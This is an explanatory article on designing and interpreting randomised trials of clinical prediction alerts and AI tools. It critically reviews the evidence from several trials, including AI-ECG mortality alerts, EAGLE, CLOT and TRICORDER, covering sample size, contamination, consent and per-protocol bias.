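Here p₀ and p₁ are the event rates without and with the tool. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test. The value of z₂ depends on the *power*, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The squared sum is 7.85. If investigators randomise everyone, they need:

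n = 7.85 × (0.0154 × 0.9846 + 0.0142 × 0.9858) / 0.0012² ≈ 159,000 per group

If they randomise only flagged patients, they need:

n = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 per group

Researchers would have to score about 107,000 people to find those 6,400 or so flagged patients. They would score a third as many people as in the larger trial, which requires 318,000, and follow up one-fiftieth as many.

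Even a trial of flagged patients can be large when the event is rare. Nercessian and colleagues planned a hypothetical trial of MRI scans for women whom a mammogram model places in the top 5% for risk. The trial would need 20,392 women, with four controls for each woman scanned, to detect a 30% fall in an outcome that affects 2% of them. The model would have to score about 408,000 women to find that many.

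The smaller trial, which enrols only flagged patients, does not measure outcomes in the 94% whom the tool does not flag. Suppose staff are so busy with flagged patients that the risk for everyone else rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. For every 100,000 people scored, the tool then prevents 120 events among flagged patients and causes 94 among the others. The smaller trial would show the full 2-point benefit but miss the 94 extra events. It would also miss any harm to patients whose doctors were reassured by the absence of a flag.

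With silent scoring, investigators can compromise by randomising everyone but making flagged patients the main comparison. In the example, they need about 53,500 people per group instead of 159,000. They also have records for the unflagged patients, but too few to rule out a small harm. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 unflagged patients per group.

### Ignored flags and good usual care

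The calculation so far assumes that every flagged patient in the tool group gets the action and no one in the control group does. If clinicians act on only half the flags, and those patients are typical of everyone flagged, the event rate falls from 10% to 9% instead of 8%. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed, to about 13,500 flagged patients per group.

Usual care also narrows the difference between trial groups, because some control patients get the follow-up test anyway. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that in the EAGLE trial, 38.1% of flagged patients in the control group had a heart ultrasound, compared with 49.6% of those whose doctors were emailed the flags. The tool therefore changed the care of about one flagged patient in nine. Among all patients, flagged or not, 18.2%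 of the control group and 19.2% of the tool group had the scan.

The table applies these shares to the invented example, in which flagged patients have a 10% risk without the action and an 8% risk with it. The last row takes only its percentages from EAGLE, whose outcome, new diagnoses, was much more common.

| Flagged patients who get the action: usual care → tool | Everyone randomised, per group | Only flagged patients randomised, per group | People scored to find the flagged patients |
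|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% → 100% | 159,000 | 3,200 | 107,000 |
| 0% → 50% | 648,000 | 13,500 | 450,000 |
| 38.1% → 49.6% | 12.1 million | 246,000 | 8.2 million |

No one will run a trial of the size in the last row. Investigators in that position have to choose an earlier outcome, such as a diagnosis, or get more clinicians to act.

The 2023 kidney trial had the same problem. Doctors stopped anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, in 79% of control patients taking them and 82% of those with alerts. Wilson and colleagues had expected a benefit in patients taking these drugs but found none. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* advises investigators to base the sample size on how people comply in ordinary care.

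If clinicians ignore flags only for patients they correctly recognise the action won't help, the average benefit stays at 2 points. Wang and Baiocchi suggest estimating the effect in cases where the clinician *yields*, meaning that she follows the tool's recommendation but would have decided otherwise without it. Analysts do this by dividing the overall effect by the share of decisions in which she yields. In EAGLE, the flags raised new diagnoses among flagged patients by 5 points and scans by 11.5 points. Dividing the first by the second suggests that about 43% of the extra scans led to a new diagnosis, slightly more than the 38% for scans in the control group. This calculation assumes that flags affect diagnoses only through scans, and that no doctor skips a scan *because* the tool recommended it.

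### The software changes

A drug's molecule stays the same throughout a trial, but developers retrain prediction models because the models lose accuracy as patients and medical practice change. Hospitals also adjust the models' thresholds. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues consider randomised trials often too costly, slow and rigid to keep up. The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a trial typically takes a year or more, by which time the model may be out of date.

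When the definition of a disease changes during a trial, the result is harder to interpret, because the cases counted before the change are not the same kind as those counted after it. The review gives the example of sepsis, which new international guidelines in 2016 defined by failing organs instead of signs of inflammation. The review predicts "catastrophic confounding" in any trial that spans such a change. That is too strong for a trial that runs both groups at the same time, because the new definition applies to both and random assignment keeps them comparable. The warning applies better to a trial in which more and more sites adopt the tool over time, because the change in definition then overlaps with the rollout.

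Investigators can freeze the model and its threshold until the trial ends. They then know exactly what they tested, but patients may be cared for over several months using a model whose performance is getting worse, and the result may apply to a version the hospital is about to replace. If investigators allow updates, they test the model and the policy for maintaining it together. *AI as an intervention* recommends adaptive trials, which can change by preset rules as data arrive, but expresses doubt that even these will keep pace. Some researchers instead reuse data from one trial to assess the next version of a model.

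### Whether to ask for consent

Investigators in drug trials normally ask patients for consent. In an alert trial, asking can reveal to control patients the information that investigators mean to withhold. F. Perry Wilson, who led the kidney trials, describes the problem in The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021). His team could not tell control patients that they had a kidney injury and then ask them not to mention it to their doctors.

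US research regulations, known as the Common Rule, let an ethics board waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and asking for consent is impracticable (*Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials*). Wilson's team argued, and the board agreed, that an alert posed minimal risk because it only gathered data already in the patient's record. As a precaution, the team left intravenous fluids off the menu of suggested orders linked from the alert. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* quotes similar grounds from another alert trial: clinicians did not have to respond, and the alert only added to standard care.

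Clinicians can also be research subjects in these trials. In the protocol for *Implementing an evidence-based computerized decision support system linked to electronic health records*, a trial of reminders in cancer care, the doctors are the participants. Signed consent was ruled out as unworkable and a threat to the validity of the results. Review boards for other trials have accepted notice and a chance to refuse. In *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, doctors learned of the trial by email and had three weeks to opt out. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, prescribers could leave at any time, and a safety board reviewed harms that occurred within 30 days of an alert.

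The first kidney trial then cast doubt on the idea that an alert carries minimal risk. Overall, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had a worsening injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of the others. The team checked that they had not swapped the groups by mistake, looked for harmful treatment and reviewed every death at those hospitals, but found no cause. The difference is based on 92 deaths, and Wilson and colleagues compared teaching with non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, so it may be due to chance. The alerts did clearly affect treatment, though. Across all six hospitals, doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without, even though the alert's menu did not include fluids.

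The safety checks were unlikely to catch the problem. The formal interim analysis came before the non-teaching hospitals had enrolled anyone, and the monitoring board did not analyse the hospitals separately. *Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results* describes a later plan for a separate safety analysis at non-teaching hospitals, after which an outside board would decide whether the study should continue.

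Supporters of consent waivers point out that a hospital can switch on the same alert for everyone without asking patients. Wilson finds it strange that an alert might need no real oversight in ordinary use yet be impossible to study rigorously. Monach and Branch-Elliman (2021) argue that ethics boards often confuse the risk of an intervention with the risk of taking part in research. By that reasoning, a patient in a trial's alert group faces the same risk from the alert as a patient in a hospital that uses it outside a trial.

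The argument against waiving consent is that patients lose the chance to judge a risk that experts may have misjudged. This argument is stronger when an alert leads straight to a biopsy or a new drug, because both the alert and the procedure or drug must then meet the minimal-risk standard. Randomising whole hospitals does not remove the need for consent, and Hemming and Taljaard warn against choosing a cluster trial in the belief that it does.

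### Design choices and their costs

| Difficulty | Design choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians ignore flags | Have the trial team arrange the action for flagged patients | The result no longer shows what clinicians would do with the tool |
| Clinicians see the flags | Count deaths or other objective outcomes, and blind the people who assess them | Such outcomes are often rare, so the trial needs more patients |
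| Clinicians apply what they learn to control patients | Randomise clinicians or clinics | The trial needs more patients, and late recruitment can make the groups differ |
| Clinicians' habits change with use | Give clinicians the tool continuously, and start or stop it at random times | The trial may need hundreds or thousands of clinicians |
| Usual care already catches many cases | Measure usual care first, and run the trial where it leaves a gap | The result may not apply to hospitals with better usual care |
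| Most people are never flagged | Randomise only flagged patients | The trial misses any effect on everyone else |
| Most people are never flagged | Randomise everyone, score both groups silently and compare flagged patients | The trial is larger and still can't rule out small harms to unflagged patients |
| The software changes | Freeze the model and threshold | The result may describe an outdated version |
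| Asking for consent reveals the warning | Seek a waiver, notify clinicians and monitor safety at each hospital | Patients take part without having agreed to the risk |

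## Trials that show alerts for some patients and withhold them for others

A hospital can test a prediction model by scoring every patient but showing clinicians the results for only a randomly chosen half. Such a trial can be cheap, because the medical record already holds the outcomes and the software that sends the alerts can also assign the groups. In CLOT, a trial of clot prediction at a US children's hospital, a hidden rule in the record system drew a random value at each admission, so a child who returned during the trial could switch groups. In a Taiwanese trial of ECG alerts, the investigators divided all possible medical record numbers between the two groups before they started, so each patient stayed in the same group at every visit.

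Silent scoring lets investigators compare flagged patients whose doctors received an alert with flagged patients whose doctors did not. The comparison is fair only if flags arise in the same way in both groups, which may not be true when a model rescores patients every day. After an alert, clinicians order tests and consultations that become inputs to the model, so the next score partly reflects the alert. The model in CLOT, for example, counts consultations with cardiologists and infectious-disease specialists. Investigators can avoid this problem by following each patient from the first flag, which no earlier alert can have influenced.

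The drawback is that the same clinicians treat both groups, so what they learn from alerts may affect how they treat patients whose alerts are withheld. How much of this contamination occurs depends on whether they can apply those lessons to other patients. Clinicians can reuse a reminder to stop a certain painkiller when the kidneys fail, but they learn little about the next patient from a neural network's warning about an ECG pattern that no doctor can see. Because contamination only makes the groups more alike, it can hide a benefit or a harm but can't create or reverse one.

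### An alert for the risk of death

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert for patients at high risk of dying. A neural network estimated the risk from the ECG, and the system flagged patients whose score exceeded 95% of the scores in an earlier, broader population. The trial included 39 doctors and 15,965 patients in emergency and inpatient departments in Taiwan. It randomised individual patients, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

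When the model flagged a patient in the alert group, the doctor received a smartphone message. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, the message reported a high risk of death and added, "Please intensively attend to patient's conditions," without naming a test or treatment.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died. The *hazard ratio*, which compares the rates at which patients died over that time, was 0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.99. In a conference abstract with the same title as the registry entry, Lin, Lin and Liu give the number of flagged patients in each group and the share who died. The approximate numbers of deaths follow from the percentages:

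| | Alert group | Control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged patients | 709 | 688 |
| Deaths among them | 113 (16.0%) | 158 (23.0%) |
| Unflagged patients | 7,292 | 7,276 |
| Deaths among them | about 175 (2.4%) | about 184 (2.5%) |

The overall result is fragile, because fewer than ten more deaths in the alert group would have widened the interval to include no effect. The result among flagged patients is stronger (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.90). If the alert group had simply been healthier from the start, its unflagged patients should also have done better, but they hardly did.

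Among flagged patients, there was one fewer death for every 14 people whose doctors received a text message alert. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol considers this as good as or better than the most effective treatments in medicine, such as statins for people who already have heart disease.

### Whether cardiac deaths fell by 93%

The reported effect on cardiac deaths is even larger. Among flagged patients, 0.2% of the alert group and 2.4% of the control group died of heart disease, a hazard ratio of 0.07 (interval 0.01 to 0.56).

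These percentages correspond to about 16 cardiac deaths in the control group and one or two in the alert group. The published interval suggests that the alert group probably had only one. For rare events, the standard error of the logarithm of a hazard ratio is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. With 1 and 16 deaths, the standard error is 1.03 and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.53, close to the published one. With 2 and 16, it would run from 0.02 to 0.30.

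The estimate is unstable because it depends on one death, and three more would have raised the hazard ratio to about 0.28. The data support a fall in cardiac deaths, but a 93% fall is not a credible forecast for another hospital. Cause of death is also partly a judgement when someone has several illnesses. Doctors did more heart tests after an alert, and the results could have changed which cause they recorded.

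Fewer cardiac deaths also account for only about 2.2 points of the 7-percentage-point reduction in mortality among flagged patients. In the control group, flagged patients were also more likely than unflagged ones to die of cancer or sepsis, so the model seems to detect general illness as well as heart problems.

Lin, Liu and colleagues could not establish how the alerts lowered mortality. Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care, more treatment for abnormal heart rhythms, and more heart ultrasounds and blood-salt tests. In *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023), lead researcher Chin Lin says that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, because doctors would have given the others intensive care anyway. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, suggests that the predictions may have mattered less than the extra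 time and testing, since closely watched patients tend to do better.

Even if Khera's explanation is right, the package could still benefit patients. But an ordinary early-warning score based on pulse, blood pressure and breathing might do as much good if it triggered the same message, which matters to a hospital choosing what to install. A trial could test this by using the AI score to trigger the message in one group and the ordinary score to trigger it in another. Alerts are easier to interpret when they call for one definite treatment. In another trial from the same group, summarised in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, AI checked ECGs for signs of a heart attack that requires doctors to reopen a blocked artery. The median time from arrival to that procedure was 82 minutes with alerts and 96 without.

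Contamination can't have produced the difference in deaths, but competition between patients for doctors' time and intensive-care beds could have added to it. If doctors treated some patients sooner because of alerts, flagged control patients may have waited longer than they would have in a hospital without alerts. Any harm from that delay would make the tool look more beneficial than it was. If the control group's 23.0% mortality was no higher than that of similar patients before the trial, competition probably played little part.

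The National Defense Medical Center, where the researchers developed the algorithm, has licensed it to the computer manufacturer Quanta. Many of the investigators may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals, 14 of which had adopted it by November 2023, according to Merschel. Repeating the trial elsewhere, with investigators who have no stake in the product, would do more to establish the size of the effect than further analysis of these data.

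### Finding weak hearts on the wards

Many of the same researchers ran the trial that assigned patients by record number, which tested another ECG model on inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) randomised 13,631 patients at one hospital. The model flagged about 9% of each group as likely to have a low ejection fraction, and doctors saw an on-screen warning for flagged patients in the alert group. Within 30 days, 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the control group were newly diagnosed with the condition (hazard ratio 1.50, interval 1.11 to 2.03).

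In EAGLE, the primary-care trial, alerts led doctors to scan more of the flagged patients. On the Taiwanese wards, doctors ordered an ultrasound for 37% of flagged patients in the alert group and 43% in the control group, but 34.2% of the scans in the alert group found a weak heart, compared with 20.2% in the control group.

Tsai and colleagues attribute the higher yield to cardiologists. Among flagged patients, 29.3% of the alert group had a cardiology consultation, compared with 23.5% of the control group. The review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* repeats this explanation. The counts offer it only partial support:

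| Flagged patients | Alert group | Control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| **With a cardiology consultation** | 184 | 137 |
| Scanned | 96 | 68 |
| Newly diagnosed | 36 | 17 |
| **Without a cardiology consultation** | 445 | 446 |
| Scanned | 135 | 180 |
| Newly diagnosed | 43 | 33 |

The yield rose by about the same amount whether or not a cardiologist saw the patient: from 25% to 38% with a consultation and from 18% to 32% without. The 629 flagged patients in the alert group had 79 diagnoses, compared with the 54 expected at the control group's overall rate. If the alert had changed only the number of consultations, and diagnosis rates with and without a consultation had stayed as in the control group, they would have had about 56. On this calculation, the extra consultations explain about 2 of the 25 additional diagnoses.

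That figure may be too low, because patients who saw a cardiologist because of an alert may have been more likely than usual to have a weak heart. But even if the consultations produced every additional diagnosis among patients who saw a cardiologist, they would explain only 18 of the 25. Tsai and colleagues looked at consultations only after seeing that scans had not increased, and they present this explanation as a hypothesis. Doctors may also have examined flagged patients more carefully before deciding whom to scan, and some of the rise in yield may be due to chance.

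The trial also departed from its registered plan, which was to enrol 84,000 patients at several hospitals and count ejection fractions of 35% or less within 90 days. The investigators instead ran it at one hospital and counted ejection fractions of 50% or less within 30 days. They did not update the registry until October 2024, more than a year after they stopped enrolling. They say they decided on the change early because milder cases matter among inpatients. The change could have affected the result, because the alerts did not find more of the most severe cases. Among flagged patients, doctors diagnosed an ejection fraction of 30% or less in 15 people in the alert group and 17 in the control group.

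Deaths within 30 days were similar, at 4.3% and 4.5% (hazard ratio interval 0.84 to 1.17). Thirty days is a short time for heart-failure drugs to affect survival, and about half of the flagged patients in the alert group had neither a consultation nor a scan. Contamination is unlikely to explain the lack of extra scans. It might have led doctors to scan more control patients, but it can't explain why they scanned a larger share of flagged patients in the control group than in the alert group.

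### Preventing clots in children

*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) describes the CLOT trial, in which a model estimated each child's risk of a blood clot on admission and every day afterwards. If the risk reached 2.5% for a child in the alert group, a haematologist read the child's record and decided whether a preventive dose of a blood thinner was suitable. If so, she recommended it in person or by phone to the child's doctors, who never saw the model's estimate.

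The trial covered 17,427 admissions. Children developed clots in 77 admissions in the alert group (0.9%) and 58 in the control group (0.7%), a difference of 2.2 more per 1,000 admissions with the tool (interval 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more). The model predicted clots well in the control group, with an AUC of 0.80, and flagged 86% of the children who developed them.

Most flags did not lead to treatment. The haematologists worked on the trial only on weekdays, so they reviewed 490 of the 974 flagged admissions in the alert group. They ruled out a blood thinner in 203 of these, for reasons such as extreme prematurity, planned surgery or a risk of bleeding, and recommended it in the other 287. The children's doctors started it in 74 of those 287 (25.8%). When they declined, they often said that the child was about to go home, that a central line (a tube in a large vein, which can cause clots) would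 soon come out, or that another specialist had advised against it.

Walker and colleagues think the tool failed chiefly because doctors so rarely accepted the advice. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which ran the trial, gives the same explanation and said that its researchers were planning another trial to understand doctors' reluctance. But most of the clots occurred elsewhere:

| Flagged admissions in the alert group | Admissions | Clots |
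|---|---:|---:|
| Not reviewed, or blood thinner ruled out | 687 | 55 |
| Blood thinner recommended but not started | 213 | 9 |
| Blood thinner recommended and started | 74 | 7 |
| Total | 974 | 71 |

Even if doctors had accepted every recommendation and the drug had prevented all 9 clots in the second row, the alert group would have had 68 clots, compared with 58 in the control group. The trial was large enough to detect a fall from 10 clots per 1,000 admissions to about 6, or about 35 fewer clots in the alert group. To prevent that many, the team would have had to review children at weekends and find an alternative for those who could not take a blood thinner.

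The clot rate was higher when doctors accepted the advice (9.5%) than when they declined it (4.2%), but this does not show that the drug was harmful, because doctors may have chosen to treat the children who worried them most. After adjustment for predicted risk, the comparison of treated children with flagged control children was too imprecise to show benefit or harm.

The doctors also worried about bleeding, and the trial did not resolve that concern. Three of the 74 treated children had minor bleeds and none had a major one, which Walker and colleagues take as reassuring. But with only 74 admissions, the true rate of major bleeding could still be nearly 5%. Only 5.4% of flagged children in the control group developed a clot, so a major bleeding rate near that would cancel the benefit.

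Contamination is a poor explanation for the result in CLOT. Doctors rejected the haematologist's advice in three out of four cases, so they were unlikely to apply it unprompted to children in the control group. In any case, treatment differed little between the groups. Children received a preventive blood thinner in 2.7% of admissions in the alert group and 1.8% in the control group.

### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

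The Hypotension Prediction Index is commercial software that estimates the chance that a patient's blood pressure will soon fall too low. It avoids some of the obstacles in CLOT because an anaesthetist can act on a warning within minutes, usually without persuading anyone else. Low blood pressure during surgery often precedes kidney damage, so preventing it might also prevent the damage.

*Year in Review 2025*, a survey of research in cardiac anaesthesia, describes a pilot trial by Habicher and colleagues in 150 patients having lung surgery. When the index reached 70%, anaesthetists in the alert group followed a protocol. They gave fluid if measurements suggested it would help, a drug to strengthen the heartbeat if the heart was pumping too little blood, and a drug to tighten the blood vessels if blood pressure was still low. These patients had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure,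 but 5 of 75 had kidney injury afterwards, compared with 3 of 71 under standard care.

Those numbers are far too small to show whether the tool protects the kidneys. They are compatible with a 60% lower risk or a risk six times as high. A trial would need about 1,900 patients per group to detect a fall in kidney injury from 6% to 4% with 80% power. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* (Akbari, Koch and colleagues, 2025), another pilot trial, likewise reports shorter, rarer and milder episodes of low blood pressure, in patients having face, jaw, ear, nose and throat surgery.

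A reduction in low blood pressure is weak evidence that patients benefit, because a protocol that leads anaesthetists to give drugs that raise blood pressure almost guarantees it. Whether patients benefit depends on whether the low blood pressure was harming them and whether the extra fluid and drugs also cause harm.

The lung-surgery trial also can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the protocol, since patients under standard care had neither. A blood-pressure alarm set slightly above the danger level might work as well as the index. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, note that researchers dispute earlier evidence for the index's accuracy and do not know whether ordinary blood pressure could replace it. Investigators could test this by giving both groups the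 same protocol and triggering it with the index in one group and a blood-pressure threshold in the other.

Anaesthetists who see alerts for some patients could learn to treat falling blood pressure earlier in control patients too. Any such contamination in the lung-surgery trial was too small to remove the difference in blood pressure between the groups. The lack of a kidney benefit is therefore more likely due to the trial's small size, or to a weak link between brief low pressure and kidney damage, than to contamination.

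### Alerts for kidney injury

Contamination is more plausible in the 2021 trial of kidney-injury alerts, because the alerts follow a fixed rule that a doctor who has seen a few of them can apply to the next patient's blood test without an alert. Wilson and colleagues found that patients with alerts had 1.02 times the control group's risk of worsening injury, dialysis or death (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

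Contamination could be hiding a small benefit, but probably not a large one. The largest benefit within the interval is a 7% reduction in risk. If the alerts really reduced risk by 20%, contamination would have had to remove about two-thirds of that effect to bring it down to 7%, far more than the enlarged sample allowed for.

A simpler explanation is that the alerts did not lead to any effective treatment. Physician's Weekly describes the changes in care as slight: more urine and blood tests, and more notes in the record that the patient had a kidney injury. The later trial's alerts gave doctors something more definite to do, and *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that one subgroup of patients did better.

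Contamination can't explain the higher death rate with alerts at the two non-teaching hospitals, because any contamination there would have made the difference look smaller. If the two groups were the same size, about 59 patients at those hospitals died with alerts and 33 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about three times in a thousand for a single comparison planned in advance. The investigators had not planned this one, so chance is a more likely explanation than that figure suggests.

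An earlier trial by Wilson's group (2015) found that dialysis was more common among surgical patients whose doctors received alerts. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury but also with more dialysis, and not with fewer deaths. More dialysis could mean that doctors treated severe injury sooner, or that they treated some patients who would have recovered without it.

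*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a later randomised trial, reports in its introduction that seven of ten non-randomised studies had found better patient outcomes, such as fewer deaths or shorter stays, while the three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possible harm. One likely reason for the difference is that alerts prompt staff to record milder cases of kidney injury. If a study identifies patients from those records, the average death rate falls after the hospital switches the alerts on, even if the alerts prevent no deaths.

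## Trials that randomise clinics, wards or hospitals

In the trials of kidney-injury alerts, a clinician who learned something from an alert could apply it to control patients. Investigators can prevent most of this contamination by randomising groups, so that all patients on a ward or under a given team get the same kind of care. These cluster trials also suit tools that a hospital can't easily switch on for one patient and off for the next, such as a new device in a consulting room or a weekly email about a doctor's performance.

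### What it costs to randomise groups

Patients of the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes because they live in the same area and the same doctors decide how readily to order a scan. Each further patient from one clinic therefore adds less information than a patient from a clinic not yet in the trial. The *intracluster correlation* (ICC) measures this similarity as the share of an outcome's total variation that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if patients of the same clinic are no more alike than patients of different clinics, and 1 if they all have the same outcome.

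The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering multiplies the sample a trial needs. If each group has m patients, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

EAGLE, a trial of ECG flags emailed to primary-care doctors, had about 189 patients per team. With an illustrative ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 188 × 0.01, or about 2.9, so its 22,641 patients would provide as much information as about 7,900 independent ones.

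Each additional patient in the same group adds less information. With an ICC of 0.01, one team's patients can provide at most as much information as 100 independent patients. Doubling the patients per team in EAGLE from 189 to 378 would increase the effective sample size by only about a fifth, while doubling the number of teams would double it. The number of clinics or wards in a cluster trial therefore often matters more than the number of patients.

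### Emailed flags in primary care

EAGLE randomised 120 primary-care teams, with 358 clinicians, at 45 clinics or hospitals. Over eight months, the algorithm analysed ECGs done as part of routine care in adults with no known heart failure. The main outcome was a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days, which doctors made in 2.1% of patients in the tool group and 1.6% of those under usual care.

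The trial abstract of *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* reports an odds ratio of 1.32, which compares the odds of a diagnosis in the two groups, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.61 and a P value of 0.007. The P value means that a difference at least this large would arise about seven times in a thousand if the tool had no effect. The interval and P value are inconsistent, because a P value of 0.007 corresponds to an interval from about 1.08 to 1.61, so the lower limit may be a misprint.

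EAGLE's P value is close to what 22,641 independent patients would have produced, which also suggests that clustering reduced the trial's precision very little. With a design effect of 2.9, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.95 to 1.84, and the trial would not have shown a benefit.

The algorithm also scored control patients, without showing the scores to their clinicians, so the results can be split by whether it flagged the patient. The table combines figures from the abstract with counts from *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. The numbers of diagnoses are approximate because they were calculated from rounded percentages.

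| | Tool group | Usual care |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Flagged patients** | 692 | 664 |
| Had a heart ultrasound | 343 (49.6%) | 253 (38.1%) |
| Newly diagnosed | 135 (19.5%) | 96 (14.5%) |
| **Unflagged patients** | 10,881 | 10,404 |
| Had a heart ultrasound | 1,879 (17.3%) | 1,764 (17.0%) |
| Newly diagnosed | 108 (1.0%) | 81 (0.8%) |

Flagged patients account for only about 0.3 of the 0.5-point gain. The rest comes from unflagged patients, about whom no doctor received an email. That part could easily be due to chance. Alternatively, doctors who received flags may have started looking harder for weak hearts in general, although they ordered scans for unflagged patients at almost the same rate as their colleagues.

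The additional diagnoses included serious cases. Doctors found an ejection fraction of 40% or less in 0.9% of the tool group and 0.6% of the control group. But EAGLE did not measure whether earlier diagnosis reduced hospital admissions or deaths, and its 90-day follow-up was too short to show how much later doctors would have found the same patients without the tool.

The cost-effectiveness analysis fills these gaps with a simulation. It estimates that each person who has an ECG gains 0.014 years of healthy life, or about five days, at an extra cost of $386. The simulation takes the benefit of early treatment from drug trials, which may not apply to people without symptoms. It also assumes that every diagnosed patient is treated. In EAGLE, 95.3% received at least one relevant prescription.

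Half of the flagged patients in the tool group never had a scan. To find out why, Barry and colleagues interviewed 29 clinicians from the five teams that followed the flags most often and the five that followed them least often. Neither the interviewers nor the clinicians knew which of these two groups a team belonged to.

Many complaints were about responsibility. The system always sent the flag to the patient's primary-care clinician, even if an emergency department or a surgeon had ordered the ECG, so some clinicians did not know whether they were supposed to act on it. Others had no guidance on whether to repeat an earlier scan, or doubted that they could do much for a patient with a weak heart but no symptoms. Some worried about charging a patient several thousand dollars for a normal result. The emails arrived outside the medical record, and reminders left clinicians unsure which flags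 they had already dealt with. One clinician started ignoring the flags after the first couple were for patients with known heart disease.

Teams that often followed the flags made much the same complaints as teams that rarely did. The complaints are useful for redesigning the alerts, but they do not explain why some teams followed the flags more often than others.

EAGLE tested the algorithm together with the emails and reminders. The control group shows that the algorithm itself was informative. Among control patients whose doctors ordered scans for their own reasons, more than a fifth of those the algorithm had flagged without the doctors being told had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, compared with 0.8% of the others. The emails led doctors to scan more of the flagged patients. EAGLE can't show how many cases doctors would have found if the same emails had gone out about patients chosen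 by age, blood pressure and medical history.

### AI stethoscopes in general practice

EAGLE's algorithm ran on every ECG without any effort from the doctor, whereas doctors in TRICORDER had to remember to use the tool. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and a 15-second ECG during an ordinary examination. Three algorithms give yes-or-no results for low ejection fraction, valve disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

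The investigators randomised 205 UK general practices. They gave stethoscopes and training to 96 practices (701,933 registered patients), while the other 109 (851,242 patients) carried on as usual. After 12 months, the practices with stethoscopes had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (interval 0.86 to 1.02). The stethoscopes also made no clear difference to whether patients were diagnosed in the community or after an emergency admission.

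Clinicians rarely used the device. Over the year, 972 of them carried out 12,725 examinations with it, or about 13 each. According to the design paper, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, clinicians decided for themselves when to use it. In Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, one of the lead researchers says that some practices used it less over time because it added steps to each examination and did not connect well with their record systems.

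A second analysis, which was *per-protocol*, gave a very different result. It counted people according to the care they received instead of the group they were randomly assigned to. Patients whom doctors examined with the device had 2.33 times the rate of new heart failure diagnoses (interval 1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times the rate for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times the rate for valve disease. *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), a press release from the manufacturer, Eko Health, leads with these figures. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley recounts in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that news reports in August 2025 also led with them, after the investigators had presented only this analysis at a conference.

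The researchers randomly assigned practices to receive stethoscopes, but doctors chose which patients to examine with them. A doctor is more likely to use a stethoscope on a breathless patient than on one with a sore knee. Lumley explains that the researchers compared the examined patients with similar control patients who had seen a doctor at least once, though not necessarily for a heart examination. They could link records for only about half of the people examined.

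Suppose 100 patients of similar age and blood pressure visit each practice. Whatever equipment they use, doctors diagnose heart failure in four of the 20 patients who are breathless and one of the 80 who are not. If doctors use the new stethoscope only on breathless patients, 20% of the people they examine with it have heart failure, compared with 5% of control patients matched on age and blood pressure. The stethoscope therefore appears to quadruple detection, even though it changes no diagnoses. Researchers can adjust for breathlessness if doctors recorded it, but not for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion.

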